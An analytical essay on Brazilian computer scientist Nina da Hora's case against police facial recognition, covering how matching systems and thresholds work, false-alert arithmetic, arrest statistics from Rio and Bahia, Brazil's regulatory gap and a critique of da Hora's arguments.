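# Nina da Hora on police use of facial recognition in Brazil

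## Who Nina da Hora is and how Brazilian police use facial recognition

Nina da Hora is a Brazilian computer scientist who opposes police use of facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces and scores how alike they are. *Surveillance Algorithms*, an article on Brazil that covers events up to late October 2025, quotes da Hora as saying that the technology is dangerous because of the country's racial inequality, its lack of regulation and the lack of transparency in how police forces run these systems. Da Hora added that police had already used them to monitor protests, supporters' groups and street carnival, which "creates a chilling effect on the freedom to protest".

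Da Hora earned an undergraduate degree in computer science at PUC-Rio, the Catholic university in Rio de Janeiro. Much of da Hora's early work was teaching. *Nina Da Hora*, a profile from Stanford's CCSRE, a research centre on race and ethnicity, lists a YouTube channel on computing and a podcast of interviews with scientists alongside research on fairness and ethics in AI. *Ana Carolina da Hora*, an entry under da Hora's full first names from Museu do Amanhã, a Rio museum, gives the research field as computational thinking. Da Hora later earned a master's degree at Unicamp, the State University of Campinas, researching how to reduce bias in computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. Da Hora has therefore worked on fixing such systems as well as arguing against them.

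Da Hora founded and directs Instituto da Hora, a digital rights organisation, and worked with the Brazilian human rights group Conectas to publish a report on police facial recognition. Da Hora writes a column for MIT Technology Review Brasil and does research at the Center for Technology and Society of Fundação Getulio Vargas. Da Hora's public advisory roles include seats on the electoral court's transparency commission for the 2022 general election and on the council that advises the Presidency on economic and social development. Da Hora also belongs to "Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira" (roughly, "take my face out of your sights"), a campaign for a total ban on facial recognition in policing.

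### From the camera to the police stop

The video cameras used for facial recognition need not belong to the police. In Rio de Janeiro, transport companies have given the Military Police, the state force that patrols the streets, access to more than 1,000 cameras, according to Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*. The images go to a police control centre, where a program compares the faces in them with a database of suspects.

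Before it can compare anything, the software has to find the faces. A detection program marks the part of each frame that contains one, cuts it out and straightens it. A neural network then turns the cut-out into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (often several hundred) that the system uses in place of the face. Engineers train the network so that two photographs of one person produce lists that lie close together, and photographs of different people produce lists that lie far apart. A common measure of closeness treats the two lists, *a* and *b*, as vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

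*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The closer *s* is to 1, the more alike the faces are by the network's measure. Bad light, a turned head or a ten-year-old photograph on file can change the numbers, so two pictures of the same person rarely score exactly 1, and pictures of two strangers can score close to it.

The system computes this score against every face on its list and reports a match if the best score exceeds the match threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and lowering it catches more wanted people but also flags more people who aren't on the list. Thallita Lima coordinates research at O Panóptico, a project that monitors police facial recognition from the Center for Studies on Security and Citizenship (CESeC) in Rio. In *Surveillance Algorithms*, Lima correctly describes the output as probabilities rather than certainties, which is easy to forget when the score appears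 as a red alert on a screen.

Lima explains that the list comes from the National Justice Council and contains people with outstanding warrants. Lima describes it as the data that trains the algorithm, but training and searching normally use separate sets of pictures. A vendor first trains the network on a large collection of faces, and the police then use it to search the warrant list. Both sets can contribute to racial bias. A network trained on too few Black faces is worse at telling them apart, a fault that better training can reduce. Lima expects the warrant list to be made up mostly of Black people because Brazil's prison population is predominantly Black. Such a list gives a Black passer-by more chances of resembling someone on it, and better training does not change who is listed.

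After an alert, officers find the person, stop them and check their identity. This check is the first time anyone establishes who the person is, and it depends on papers that people may not be carrying. At a festival in Aracaju in 2023, police took away a woman whom the system had confused with someone else, and confirmed the mistake only when her parents brought her identity card to the station.

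### One face against many

Facial recognition is much more prone to error when police use it than when it unlocks a phone, and a difference in task helps explain why. In a technical note for the Recife research institute IP.rec, Fernandes, Branco and colleagues (2024) distinguish verification from identification, which use the same technology. Verification compares one face with one stored face, as when a phone checks that the person unlocking it is its owner. Identification, which police cameras perform, compares one captured face with everyone on a list.

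The arithmetic changes a good deal between the two. Let *f* be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison, and *N* the number of people on the list. If the comparisons are independent of one another, a passer-by who is not on the list has a chance of

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

of setting off a false positive, a reported match between two different people. For small values this is close to *N* times *f*. Take some invented figures. With *f* at one in a million, a stranger who picks up a locked phone will almost never open it. With the same *f* and a list of 10,000 people, about one innocent passer-by in a hundred triggers an alert, and a camera that sees 50,000 of them in a day produces some 500 false alerts. Suppose that 20 wanted people also walk past and the system catches 18. Then fewer than 4 per cent of the day's alerts are correct, though the software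 is wrong only once in a million comparisons.

If a stricter threshold cut *f* a hundredfold, the same camera would raise about five false alerts a day but miss more of the 20. This arithmetic doesn't prove that police systems must fail, but nobody can judge one without knowing its threshold, the size of its list and the number of faces it scans. Daniel Edler Duarte, a researcher at the State University of Rio de Janeiro and the University of São Paulo, argues in *Surveillance Algorithms* that even the 95 per cent accuracy supporters claim would leave thousands of errors. His general point is sound, but "95 per cent accuracy" could mean the share of wanted people the system catches, the share of alerts that are correct or the share of passers-by it handles properly, and these give very different numbers of wrongful stops.

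Photographic recognition is a different practice from facial recognition, despite the similar name. A witness or victim looks at photographs, often in a police album, and picks out a suspect. The process involves no similarity score, and its errors come from human memory. It has its own record of wrongful arrests in Brazil, which should be counted separately from those caused by facial recognition.

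### How far the systems have spread

Brazilian authorities present facial recognition mainly as a way to find fugitives. Ferreira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), writing from inside Rio's Military Police, examine in *Reconhecimento Facial* how effective it is in arresting people wanted by the courts. Freitas, Sousa and Nora (2025), in *A aplicação da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial na segurança pública brasileira*, summarise a wider promise that also includes protecting citizens and preventing crime.

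*Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a national survey by CESeC and the federal public defenders' office (DPU), dates the expansion from 2014, when Brazil hosted the football World Cup. It credits federal ordinance 793/2019 with consolidating the use of the technology by allowing states to spend money from the National Public Security Fund on video surveillance with facial recognition. Policing in Brazil is largely a state matter, so the federal government, whose Ministry of Justice issued the ordinance, could do more to spread the systems by paying for them than by ordering their installation. Also in 2019, then-president Jair Bolsonaro signed two decrees to create a central database of personal and biometric information on the population.

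The best-known national figures all come from CESeC and have risen steeply. The lowest, 195 projects, appears in Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. That story was circulating in April 2025, but its arrest figures stop at 2022, so the count is probably much older. *Dispersão da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial no âmbito da segurança pública brasileira* (Pereira, 2025) reproduces O Panóptico's regional totals for 2024, which add up to 306.

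The CESeC/DPU survey, released on 7 May 2025, counted 337 active projects and 81 million people potentially under surveillance. *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Rodrigues, 2025), which covered the release for the public news agency Agência Brasil, gave 376 projects and almost 83 million people as of April. The survey may have closed its data some time before publication while CESeC kept updating its map, which would explain the gap. By September 2025 the count was 442 projects and 87 million people, according to *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, slides that CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, prepared for the Chamber of Deputies.

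That last figure is more than a year old and almost certainly too low. *Forças de segurança pública expandem uso de inteligência artificial no Brasil* (Rebello, 2026) reported in November 2026 that police use of AI was still growing and had popular support. The same month, *Réveillon em Copacabana terá 77 câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (DOL, 2026) reported that Copacabana would have 77 facial recognition cameras for New Year's Eve.

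CESeC's map marks each project with a pin, coloured by status, and several projects can share a municipality. One project may be a handful of cameras and another a contract that covers dozens of towns, so the number of projects is not a count of cameras or cities. The rise from 376 to 442 projects in about five months could also partly reflect researchers getting better at finding them. Nunes told Rápido no Ar that CESeC had identified initiatives in every state, whereas *Surveillance Algorithms* reports the technology in operation in 21 of 27. The figures may differ because an initiative can exist on paper without a running system.

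CESeC's state-by-state estimate of 87 million "potentially surveilled" people, roughly two in five Brazilians, is best read as the number whose faces the systems could capture, given where the projects are. It does not mean that police cameras have scanned all of these people, let alone that they are all on a list. The estimate may include residents of covered cities who never pass a camera and miss commuters from outside who pass one twice a day. Between April and September 2025, the number of projects grew by about 18 per cent but the exposed population grew by only about 5 per cent, which suggests that many of the newly counted projects were in small places or in cities that already had one.

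### The gap in the data protection law

Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD of 2018, classes biometric data as sensitive and requires whoever collects personal data to have a legitimate purpose, take only what that purpose needs and be open about it. But article 4, section III, exempts processing done exclusively for public security, national defence, state security or the investigation and prosecution of crimes. Paragraph 1 of the article leaves those activities to a specific law, which must allow only proportionate and strictly necessary measures and must respect due process and the general principles of data protection. Congress had not passed that law when *Surveillance Algorithms* appeared, and states and cities were introducing systems on their own terms, often with no common guidelines or time limits.

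The Constitution still binds the police despite the exemption, and since 2022 it has named the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Brazil lacks detailed rules on who may go on a list, how long images may stay on file and how accurate a system must be, as well as a regulator able to enforce such rules. The national data protection authority, the ANPD, can give technical opinions on exempt processing and ask for impact reports, but it has no direct authority over police projects.

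A case from August 2026 illustrates what the police are exempt from. The ANPD ordered the state of Paraná to stop using facial recognition to take attendance in its schools, a pilot that involved about a million students at 2,136 institutions, according to SC Media's *Brazil’s data authority orders halt to facial recognition in Paraná schools* (2026). Teachers photographed their classes and software compared the faces. The authority found that the state had shown no adequate legal basis, that there were less invasive ways to take attendance, and that the scheme was disproportionate. It gave Paraná ten days to confirm that the processing had ended. The ANPD could not have stopped the state in this way if it had used the same software on the same students in the street to look for wanted people. An error there could also have led police to detain a student, a more serious harm than being wrongly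 marked absent.

The federal government has tried to regulate part of this area through a 2025 ordinance from the Ministry of Justice. Lannes and Furuya's *Portaria MJSP Nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil* examines whether state and municipal surveillance projects comply with it. An ordinance ranks below a statute, and a later minister can revoke it without a vote in Congress, so it cannot replace the specific law that article 4 requires. A bill on facial recognition by public bodies has since passed from the Chamber of Deputies to the Senate. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023), the bill was still awaiting dispatch there on 1 September 2026, so the required law was not yet in place.

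## Arrests, errors and imprisonment in Rio de Janeiro, Bahia and other states

Da Hora's opposition to police facial recognition starts from factual claims. In *Surveillance Algorithms*, da Hora says that the software makes more errors on Black faces, that the police already target young Black people and residents of poor outlying districts, and that the errors reinforce "an already violent situation". In 2021 and again in 2026, da Hora also cited a finding that 90.5 per cent of the people police arrested using facial recognition were Black. That figure is widely repeated, but it is based on fewer cases than most people who repeat it seem to realise.

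### Where the 90.5 per cent comes from

The figure comes from a 2019 report by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of researchers who monitor policing. State governments didn't answer the network's questions about their contracts and databases, so it collected cases from the press and the police forces' own channels. It found 151 arrests in four states. According to the news site Brasil de Fato, Bahia had 51.7 per cent of them, Rio de Janeiro 37.1, Santa Catarina 7.3 and Paraíba 3.3. The site gives the study period as June to October 2019 in that article, but in another it counts the same 151 arrests from March. The longer period is probably right for the arrests, since Rio's cameras had been running since Carnival.

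The 90.5 per cent figure covers only those of the 151 people whose race was recorded or could be judged by the researchers from a picture. There must have been fewer than 151 of them, because no whole number out of 151 comes to 90.5 per cent (136 gives 90.1 and 137 gives 90.7). The smallest groups that fit are 19 Black people out of 21 and 38 out of 42. If it was 38 out of 42, the true share could be anywhere from about 78 to 96 per cent because of chance alone. The sample also wasn't random, since police and newspapers choose whose picture to publish.

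Half the arrests were in Bahia, where Black people make up 80.8 per cent of the population, according to the Edgelands Institute, which studies surveillance in cities. Nationally the share is about 56 per cent, counting everyone who identifies as black or brown, as Brazilian statistics usually do. Among prisoners it is just under 70 per cent. If police had picked people at random from the four states, in proportion to the arrests in each, roughly two-thirds would have been Black. The 90.5 per cent figure therefore suggests that the arrests fell disproportionately on Black people, even compared with the prison population. But the excess is smaller than a comparison with the national population implies, and it could be as little as ten points if most of the classified cases came from Bahia.

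Later totals are larger because the counting continued. Rápido no Ar reports 184 arrests for 2019, again more than 90 per cent of them of Black people, and 509 for 2019 to 2022. The extra 33 for 2019 presumably include arrests from the last two months of the year. CESeC's Pablo Nunes told the outlet that the true number was much higher than his team could track, and official figures support this. Vargas and Ribeiro (2023) report in *Reconhecimento facial como política de segurança pública no estado da Bahia* that Bahia alone claimed 900 arrests by the first half of 2023. Most arrests are therefore missing from the national count and its breakdown by race. In 2025, *Surveillance Algorithms* still stated the 2019 finding in the present tense.

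### Rio's pilot and its expansion

Rio's Military Police began with 34 cameras at Carnival in 2019 and had 140 by 2021, according to Araújo, Cardoso and Paula (2021), in *Regulação e uso do reconhecimento facial na segurança pública do Brasil*. In July 2019 the system wrongly identified at least two people as criminals. In the better-known case, a woman was sitting on a public bench in Copacabana without her papers. Bellini and Carniel, in *Tecnologias de controle e a produção da humanidade*, recount that a camera matched her to a suspect in a murder and the hiding of a corpse, and that police arrested her. They released her after discovering that the real suspect had been in jail since an arrest in 2015 and should no longer have been on the list.

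At the Maracanã stadium the same year, seven of the 11 people police detained using the system were the wrong people, according to O Panóptico figures that Bellini and Carniel cite. Eleven cases are far too few to establish an error rate, but they don't support expanding the system either. After a 2021 raid on the Jacarezinho favela left 28 people dead, the police justified expansion on safety grounds, arguing that 22 facial recognition cameras there would help protect the lives of officers and residents, according to *Surveillance Algorithms*.

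In 2023 the force bought software from the Russian company NTechLab, and has since gained access to the transport companies' cameras. Horrara Moreira, a lawyer who coordinates the campaign da Hora belongs to, told Expresso Carioca that wrongful arrests happen either because the software confuses two faces or because the justice system leaves a warrant on file after it has expired or police have served it.

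### The police's own numbers

The best evidence on how the newer system performs, and on Moreira's distinction, comes from inside the force. Ferreira and colleagues studied central Rio in 2024, where the cameras produced 1,312 of the Military Police's 3,145 alerts. An analyst in the control room compares the pictures and checks the data before passing an alert on to officers. The alerts ended as follows:

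| Outcome | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Officers did not find the person | 753 | 57.4% |
| Arrest on a warrant | 248 | 18.9% |
| Right person, no active warrant | 139 | 10.6% |
| Wrong person | 106 | 8.1% |
| System error or missing image | 58 | 4.4% |
| Release under election-period rules | 8 | 0.6% |

Officers stopped 501 people, and 106 of those stops, about one in five, were false positives. Neither the software nor the analyst had caught these errors before the stop, which weakens the case for human review as the safeguard. The stops of 139 people without a warrant are examples of Moreira's second cause. Ferreira and colleagues attribute them to inconsistent databases and call for the force to update and unify its systems. In total, the police had no grounds to arrest 245 of the 501 people they stopped.

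The true number of false alerts was probably higher, because some of the 753 people whom officers never found must also have been innocent. If the same one-in-five rate applied to them, there would have been about 160 more. Most misidentifications evidently never reach the press. The Brasilians reports that CESeC mapped 24 cases of alleged failures nationwide between 2019 and April 2025, while one part of Rio recorded more than four times as many in a single year.

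Ferreira and colleagues argue that immediate release cancels out any violation of the person's rights. This seems hasty. Release limits the harm, but the person has still had to prove their identity to armed police because of a computer error. Rio's public defenders have objected to improper stops of this kind and to the secrecy of the database.

The study's main claim is that facial recognition is 309 times as effective as traditional stops at catching fugitives. About half the stops after an alert led to an arrest. Segurança Presente, a street patrol programme in the same area, stopped 53,218 people and recorded 86 captures and served warrants, about one for every 618 stops. The comparison exaggerates the cameras' advantage, because patrol officers mostly stop people for reasons other than finding a fugitive. Still, if the aim is to serve a warrant, an alert is a far better reason to stop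 somebody than an officer's hunch. That is a real argument for the technology, and people who worry about racial profiling should take it seriously, since officers' hunches have also been racially biased. But the public would benefit only if alerts replaced stops based on hunches, and the patrols still made their 53,218 stops while the cameras were running.

The cameras also increased the number of arrests by less than 248. Police in the area served 699 warrants in 2024, the most in any year since at least 2012, compared with an average of 603 a year from 2016 to 2019. Without the cameras' 248, the total would have been 451, so they probably found some people whom officers would have caught anyway. Ferreira and colleagues say that measuring the technology's impact will take several years of data.

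Most of these fugitives were not dangerous either. Unpaid child support, for which Brazilian courts can order a short civil detention, accounted for 148 of the arrests. Robbery accounted for 42, and homicide and femicide for 13. Finding 13 people wanted for killings is a substantial result, but the phrase "248 fugitives" suggests a much more dangerous group.

### Why good software still produces false alerts

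Even software that is good at comparing faces can be wrong in half of the stops it prompts, because innocent passers-by far outnumber wanted people. At a hypothetical street party with 50,000 people, 50 of them wanted, a system that detects 90 per cent of the wanted people and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everybody else would raise 45 correct alerts and about 50 false ones. If only five people there were wanted, it would raise four or five correct alerts and still about 50 false ones.

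Results can be worse in real crowds. At the 2019 Micareta, a street carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, cameras captured more than 1.3 million faces and raised 903 alerts. Police served 18 warrants and made 15 arrests. Brasil de Fato reported that more than 96 per cent of the alerts led to nothing, which is correct only if the warrants and arrests involved different people. If the arrests were among the served warrants, the figure is 98 per cent. Some of the other alerts may still have been correct, since officers may have failed to find many of the people, as they did in Rio.

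Suppose that half the people at the imaginary party are Black, and that the system wrongly flags 0.15 per cent of Black people and 0.05 per cent of the others. There are still about 50 false alerts, but 37 or 38 of them flag Black people. The overall accuracy is unchanged, so a vendor's single accuracy figure can't rule out this disparity.

The best-known evidence of bias is only indirect evidence about the software Brazilian police use. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, against 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Bellini and Carniel present this as a test of facial recognition, but searching a list for a matching face is a different task. A 2019 study by NIST, the US standards institute that tests facial recognition products, is more relevant.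 It found that many algorithms produced more false matches for African American and Asian faces than for white ones, though the gap varied widely between products. Nunes says in the slides for the Chamber of Deputies that studies from 2025 still find bias despite technical progress.

NIST has also tested NTechLab, Rio's supplier. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the company ranked first on police mugshots in 2021 and 19th in a 2025 report, out of some 400 companies. These rankings may not hold for street cameras, because a mugshot shows a still face looking into the camera, while people in the street move, turn away and wear hats. An overall ranking also doesn't show whether accuracy differs by race. Rio uses a match threshold of 77 per cent similarity, which the manufacturer considers very high, but that figure means little without the corresponding error rates.

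Good evidence supports da Hora's claim that such software has tended to err more on Black faces. The size of the gap in Rio's system, as used on the streets, is a separate question, and the Military Police may already hold the data to estimate it. The records behind the officers' study include a field called "heteroatribuição", which normally means the race that somebody else assigns to a person. The published article does not break down the 248 arrests or the 106 mistakes by race.

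### Bahia and other states

Bahia was the first state to use facial recognition to look for fugitives, starting in 2018. Vargas and Ribeiro put the investment at about R$650 million by 2023. *Surveillance Algorithms* gives a total of $126.35 million through July 2026, covering 78 of the state's 417 municipalities. These sums are nearly equal at around five reais to the dollar, so both are probably the value of the whole contract, and dividing it by the 900 arrests of the early years would overstate the cost per arrest.

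Vargas and Ribeiro also report that recognition errors had led to no arrests in Bahia up to their cut-off date. Their evidence includes a questionnaire that the state ombudsman's office answered, so this claim may rest on the state's own account. Even if it is true, it could mislead, because officers who stop the wrong person and release them after checking their papers don't have to record an arrest. At the ratio that Ferreira and colleagues found in Rio, 900 arrests would come with almost 400 stops of the wrong person.

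More than half of Bahia's arrests were for minor crimes, according to a report by CESeC and the internet policy group Lapin cited in *Surveillance Algorithms*. Thallita Lima of O Panóptico adds that crime rates have not improved and that killings by police have increased. Bahia recorded nearly 7,000 homicides in 2022 and had 12 of the 50 cities with the highest homicide rates. These figures weaken the government's claim that the project is a success, but they don't show that the cameras failed. The homicide rate might have been higher without them, and a tool for serving old warrants was unlikely to affect it much.

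São Paulo's first large facial recognition system checked whether passengers on public transport were using somebody else's free pass. The city began using it in 2017 and blocked more than 300,000 cards in two years, as Araújo and colleagues report. Its later policing programme, Smart Sampa, looks for wanted people in the street. The city government advertises the arrests on a public display, but a count of arrests leaves out the people whom officers stop by mistake.

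Gildeane Taislane Santos was the woman whom police took from the Pré-Caju festival in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe, in November 2023. *Surveillance Algorithms* confusingly sets the scene partly in Copacabana. Santos says that officers took her phone, smashed her glass on the floor and put her in a police car. She later filed a complaint with the police internal affairs office.

An identity card exposes the mistake in a case like hers, but it could not have helped José Domingos Leitão, a 52-year-old bricklayer from Ilha Grande in Piauí. Bellini and Carniel describe how the Federal District's civil police linked his photograph in a national register to an image of a man robbing a department store in Brasília, more than 2,000 kilometres away. Leitão had spent that day building a wall at a neighbour's house. Police arrested him, flew him to Brasília and held him for three days. The false match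 had led to the warrant, with no live camera involved, so checking his papers would only have confirmed that he was the man named on it.

Official surveys can easily miss this use of stored photographs. In ConJur's *Ainda sem regulação, estados prendem centenas de pessoas utilizando reconhecimento facial* (2024), Piauí, Santa Catarina and the Federal District said they did not use facial recognition for public security. Yet the Federal District's police had produced the match against Leitão, and the 2019 study had counted arrests in Santa Catarina. Santa Catarina and the Federal District may have stopped by 2024, or may have thought the question was about live cameras. Bellini and Carniel also cite 73 mistaken identifications between 2012 and 2020, including 58 of Black men. That period begins six years before Bahia's system, so these were probably cases of photographic recognition rather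 than software errors.

### Correct matches and the warrant list

Arrests can fall much more heavily on some groups than others even when the software identifies people correctly, although only a wrongful arrest has an identifiable victim who can complain or sue over the error. People are on the warrant list because police investigated them, prosecutors charged them and a judge signed an order. If officers search young Black men more often than other people, they will find more drugs on young Black men, and more of those men will end up on the list. Police then use the cameras to find them, and the more accurate the software is, the more closely the arrests match the list.

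Suppose that 70 per cent of the wanted people at the imaginary street party are Black, about the same share as in Brazil's prisons. Then 31 or 32 of the 45 correct alerts are for Black people. Perfect software would remove the 50 false alerts and find all 50 wanted people, but 35 of them, still 70 per cent, would be Black.

Nunes told Brasil de Fato, in discussing the 2019 arrests, that facial recognition speeds up the mass imprisonment of Black people that was already under way. Drug dealing and petty theft made up almost half the cases, although many people had expected the technology to focus on crimes such as homicide. He also said that the cameras weren't necessarily in poor outlying districts. Rio had put them in Copacabana and around the Maracanã, and Salvador had put them in metro and bus stations. The inequality he describes comes much more from whom the police look for than from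 where the cameras are.

Supporters of the technology can reply that a judge issued every one of these warrants, and that ignoring them would not help the victims of violent crime, who are also disproportionately Black. This argument is good when the warrant is for murder or robbery, but weaker for small-scale drug dealing, where the number of warrants depends heavily on whom officers choose to search.

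### Errors and police violence

Da Hora's description of Brazilian policing as already violent is the best supported of these claims. Police in nine states killed 4,025 people, 87.8 per cent of them Black, according to Ponte Jornalismo's *Uma pessoa negra é morta a cada quatro horas pela polícia*. In Rio, police killed 117 people in a single operation on 28 October 2025, the highest toll on record in the state, according to CNMP's *Relatório letalidade policial*.

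There is less evidence that false alerts lead to greater violence. Police detained Santos and the woman in Copacabana, and treated Santos roughly, but did not shoot either of them. Vargas and Ribeiro list fewer deaths among officers and the people they stop as a benefit of Bahia's system, while Lima says that police killings in the state have risen. Neither claim isolates the effect of the cameras. The danger must also depend on the reason for the warrant. An officer who expects to meet a murderer will approach differently from one who expects a man behind on his child support, and warrants for unpaid child support accounted for three in five arrests in central Rio.

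## Da Hora's argument, from algorithmic racism to abolition

Da Hora's case against facial recognition changed a good deal between 2021 and 2026. At first, da Hora argued that the software continued a history of racism, but that people could reduce its effects. Da Hora later argued that institutions should stop turning faces into numbers and using those numbers to govern people, because this does harm even when the software makes no mistakes. Evidence of errors and unequal arrests is not enough to establish this much stronger claim.

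### The 2021 thesis

*Ética em IA* (2021) is the undergraduate thesis da Hora submitted at PUC-Rio under the name Ana Carolina das Neves Silva da Hora. It is about algorithmic racism, the researcher Tarcízio Silva's term for racial discrimination that digital technologies carry out or strengthen. Da Hora argues that this racism is structural, meaning it comes from how society is organised as well as from bad data or careless programming. Computer scientists therefore have to discuss it but can't solve it by themselves.

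Much of the thesis is a history that, following the scholar Simone Browne, starts with slavery in the United States, where traders branded their captives and dark skin counted as evidence that a person was a slave. Da Hora then discusses Francis Galton, the British statistician who coined the word "eugenics". Galton overlaid photographs of convicted men to look for a typical criminal face, but didn't find one. The history continues with Kodak's "Shirley cards", pictures of white women that laboratories used to calibrate skin tones, followed by photographic recognition in Brazil and then police cameras.

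The Shirley cards are a good technical parallel to facial recognition, because a network trained mostly on white faces has much the same fault as film calibrated on white skin. Galton's work is a weaker parallel, because he was trying to read character from faces, which matching software doesn't attempt. This history gives good reason to suspect bias in a new system, but only tests of that system can confirm it.

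Two of the thesis's figures are wrong. Da Hora writes that 83 per cent of people wrongly jailed in Brazil were jailed because of photographic recognition. According to the headline of the news report that the thesis cites, 83 per cent of those wrongly jailed through photographic recognition were Black. Da Hora also writes that Microsoft's software had a 93.6 per cent error rate on Black faces, citing *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 test of programs that guess a person's gender. But the highest error rate in that study was 34.7 per cent. The 93.6 per cent appears to be the share of Microsoft's errors that fell on darker-skinned people, and the program could still have been right about most darker-skinned people. Brasil de Fato made a milder mistake when it reported the 34.7 per cent as a failure to identify Black women, rather than to guess their gender correctly.

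The remedies Da Hora discusses in the thesis are reforms, such as audits, regulation and ways to mitigate harm. Da Hora also asks who writes the code, citing a survey that found no Black members in 32.7 per cent of Brazilian technology teams, and mentions San Francisco's ban on police use without calling for one in Brazil. Da Hora remarks that facial recognition collects faces without their context, and that early programmers narrowed what a face could be by translating their understanding of faces into formulas. Both remarks point towards the later argument.

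### From mitigation to refusal

By 2025 da Hora had turned against technical fixes. Da Hora's essay "Contra a métrica do mundo" ("Against the metric of the world"), published that year in *Futuros possíveis*, SSIR Brasil's special issue on AI, introduces the term computational epistemicide. The term means the destruction of ways of knowing a person when a system accepts only what it can turn into data. Da Hora finds this destruction in the choice of what to collect, the representation of people as lists of numbers, the measures that define an error, and the ownership of data and computers.

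The essay also contains some mathematics. A program usually learns by choosing, from a set *H* of candidate rules, the rule that makes the smallest average error on past examples:

*h*\* = the *h* in *H* that minimises (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ describes a person, *y*ᵢ is the recorded outcome and *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. Somebody has to choose each of these. A credit score may use a person's postcode but leave out the neighbours who would lend them money. Police records show where officers patrolled and whom they arrested, so a program that learns from them predicts police activity as much as crime. Da Hora argues that the technical definitions of fairness often conflict and that none of them addresses why a predictive system should be deciding at all. Da Hora therefore concludes that adjusting the program for fairness is not enough, and instead defends a right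 not to be computed.

This is a strong argument against software that predicts crime. It applies less well to face matching, because police patrols don't change whether two photographs show the same person. The warrant list does reflect police choices, but arguing against the face comparison itself requires a separate argument.

The essay's history of statistics has a similar limit, because a discipline's origins can't show whether a particular use of it is racist. Galton developed regression as part of a eugenic project, and Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who devised other basic methods, were eugenicists too, but researchers also use statistics to show that arrests fall disproportionately on Black people. Da Hora partly accepts this limit, writing that code can be rewritten and that the aim is to free computing from its past rather than destroy it.

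Marini, da Hora and Avila (2025), in *Recognition under suspicion*, draw on anthropology, including actor-network theory, which treats objects as well as people as participants in events. They object to reducing ethics to a technology's direct, visible effects. That approach would cover a wrongful arrest but could miss a developer's decision about what counts as a face, which is much harder to see. The article came out in November 2025, two months after the essay, but its references include a page consulted in July 2022, so some of this thinking may be older.

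In January 2026 da Hora applied the idea of computational epistemicide to images in *Imagens que a máquina lê, mundos que ela apaga*. The essay separates pictures that train a model, those that trigger an action such as a police stop, and those that circulate on social media. Da Hora argues that it occurs both when software misidentifies a face and when software doesn't treat some faces as recognisable. Da Hora had already called for abolitionist thinking in the 2025 essay, but explicitly declines to give a final verdict in this one.

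### What each step discards

In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a paper for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in computing, Da Hora compares facial recognition to the making of the creature in Mary Shelley's novel. Da Hora is more interested in how Victor Frankenstein takes bodies apart and stitches the pieces together than in the novel's usual use as a warning about inventions that escape their makers' control. In the comparison, the institution that runs the software is Frankenstein, and the embedding made from a person's face is the creature. The person whose face was used bears the consequences.

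The paper goes through the software's steps in order:

| Step | What the software keeps | What da Hora says it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | The area around the face | Body, gesture, surroundings and other people |
| Landmarks | Five reference points | Changing expression and its meaning in context |
| Alignment | 12,544 pixels in a standard pose | Variation that doesn't fit the standard, as distortion |
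| Embedding | 512 numbers | The face's remaining ties to its context |
| Distance | One similarity score | Identity as something people recognise in one another |
| Threshold | Match or no match | Degrees of doubt and room to negotiate |

Da Hora gives the compression from the aligned face to the embedding as roughly 4,000 to 1, but reducing 12,544 pixels to 512 numbers is a ratio of only about 25 to 1, or 74 to 1 if each pixel has three colour values. The 4,000 to 1 ratio fits the reduction from the whole street scene, which starts as about 2 million pixel values, most of them not part of the face. The error doesn't affect the argument, which is about the kind of information the system loses.

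A bigger problem is da Hora's claim that the landmarks reduce the face to a set of coordinates and treat everything else as noise. In the kind of system the paper analyses, the software uses the five landmarks only to rotate and scale the picture. The network then computes the embedding from the aligned picture, which still shows skin texture, scars and expression. Much of the loss that da Hora attributes to the landmarks therefore happens later, inside the network.

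Alignment matters more to the argument because it produces what da Hora calls the "canonical face", a standard that every face must fit before the software can compare it. The standard covers pose, geometry and lighting, and is not an average white face. But da Hora argues that people set such standards in a world that already treats some faces as normal and others as deviant. As evidence of uneven results, the paper cites NIST's finding of more false positives for women of African descent than for Eastern European men.

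Closeness between embeddings is also something engineers design. FaceNet, an influential system that da Hora discusses, learns from sets of three photographs. If *a* and *p* are the embeddings of two pictures of the same person and *n* is the embedding of somebody else's, training pushes the network towards

|*a* − *p*|² + *m* < |*a* − *n*|²

where *m* is a margin that the engineers choose. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2*s*, with *s* the cosine similarity, so a high similarity and a short distance mean the same thing.

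If two photographs have a similarity score of 0.42, the system reports a match at a threshold of 0.40 but not at 0.45. The faces, embeddings and score are the same in both cases, and only the police force's tolerance for error differs. Da Hora is right to call the choice of threshold a policy, because it determines how many innocent people officers will stop to find one more fugitive.

Da Hora goes further and argues that the software replaces the question of whether two pictures show the same person, which allows for context and degrees, with the question of whether two points are close enough. This seems mistaken about policing. Whether the woman Rio's police arrested in Copacabana was the murder suspect didn't depend on the threshold they had set. The match was false because she wasn't, and da Hora relies on facts of this kind to call an arrest wrongful. A score is better understood as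 evidence about who someone is, and the danger is that officers will treat it as proof.

### Epistemicide and the authority of the score

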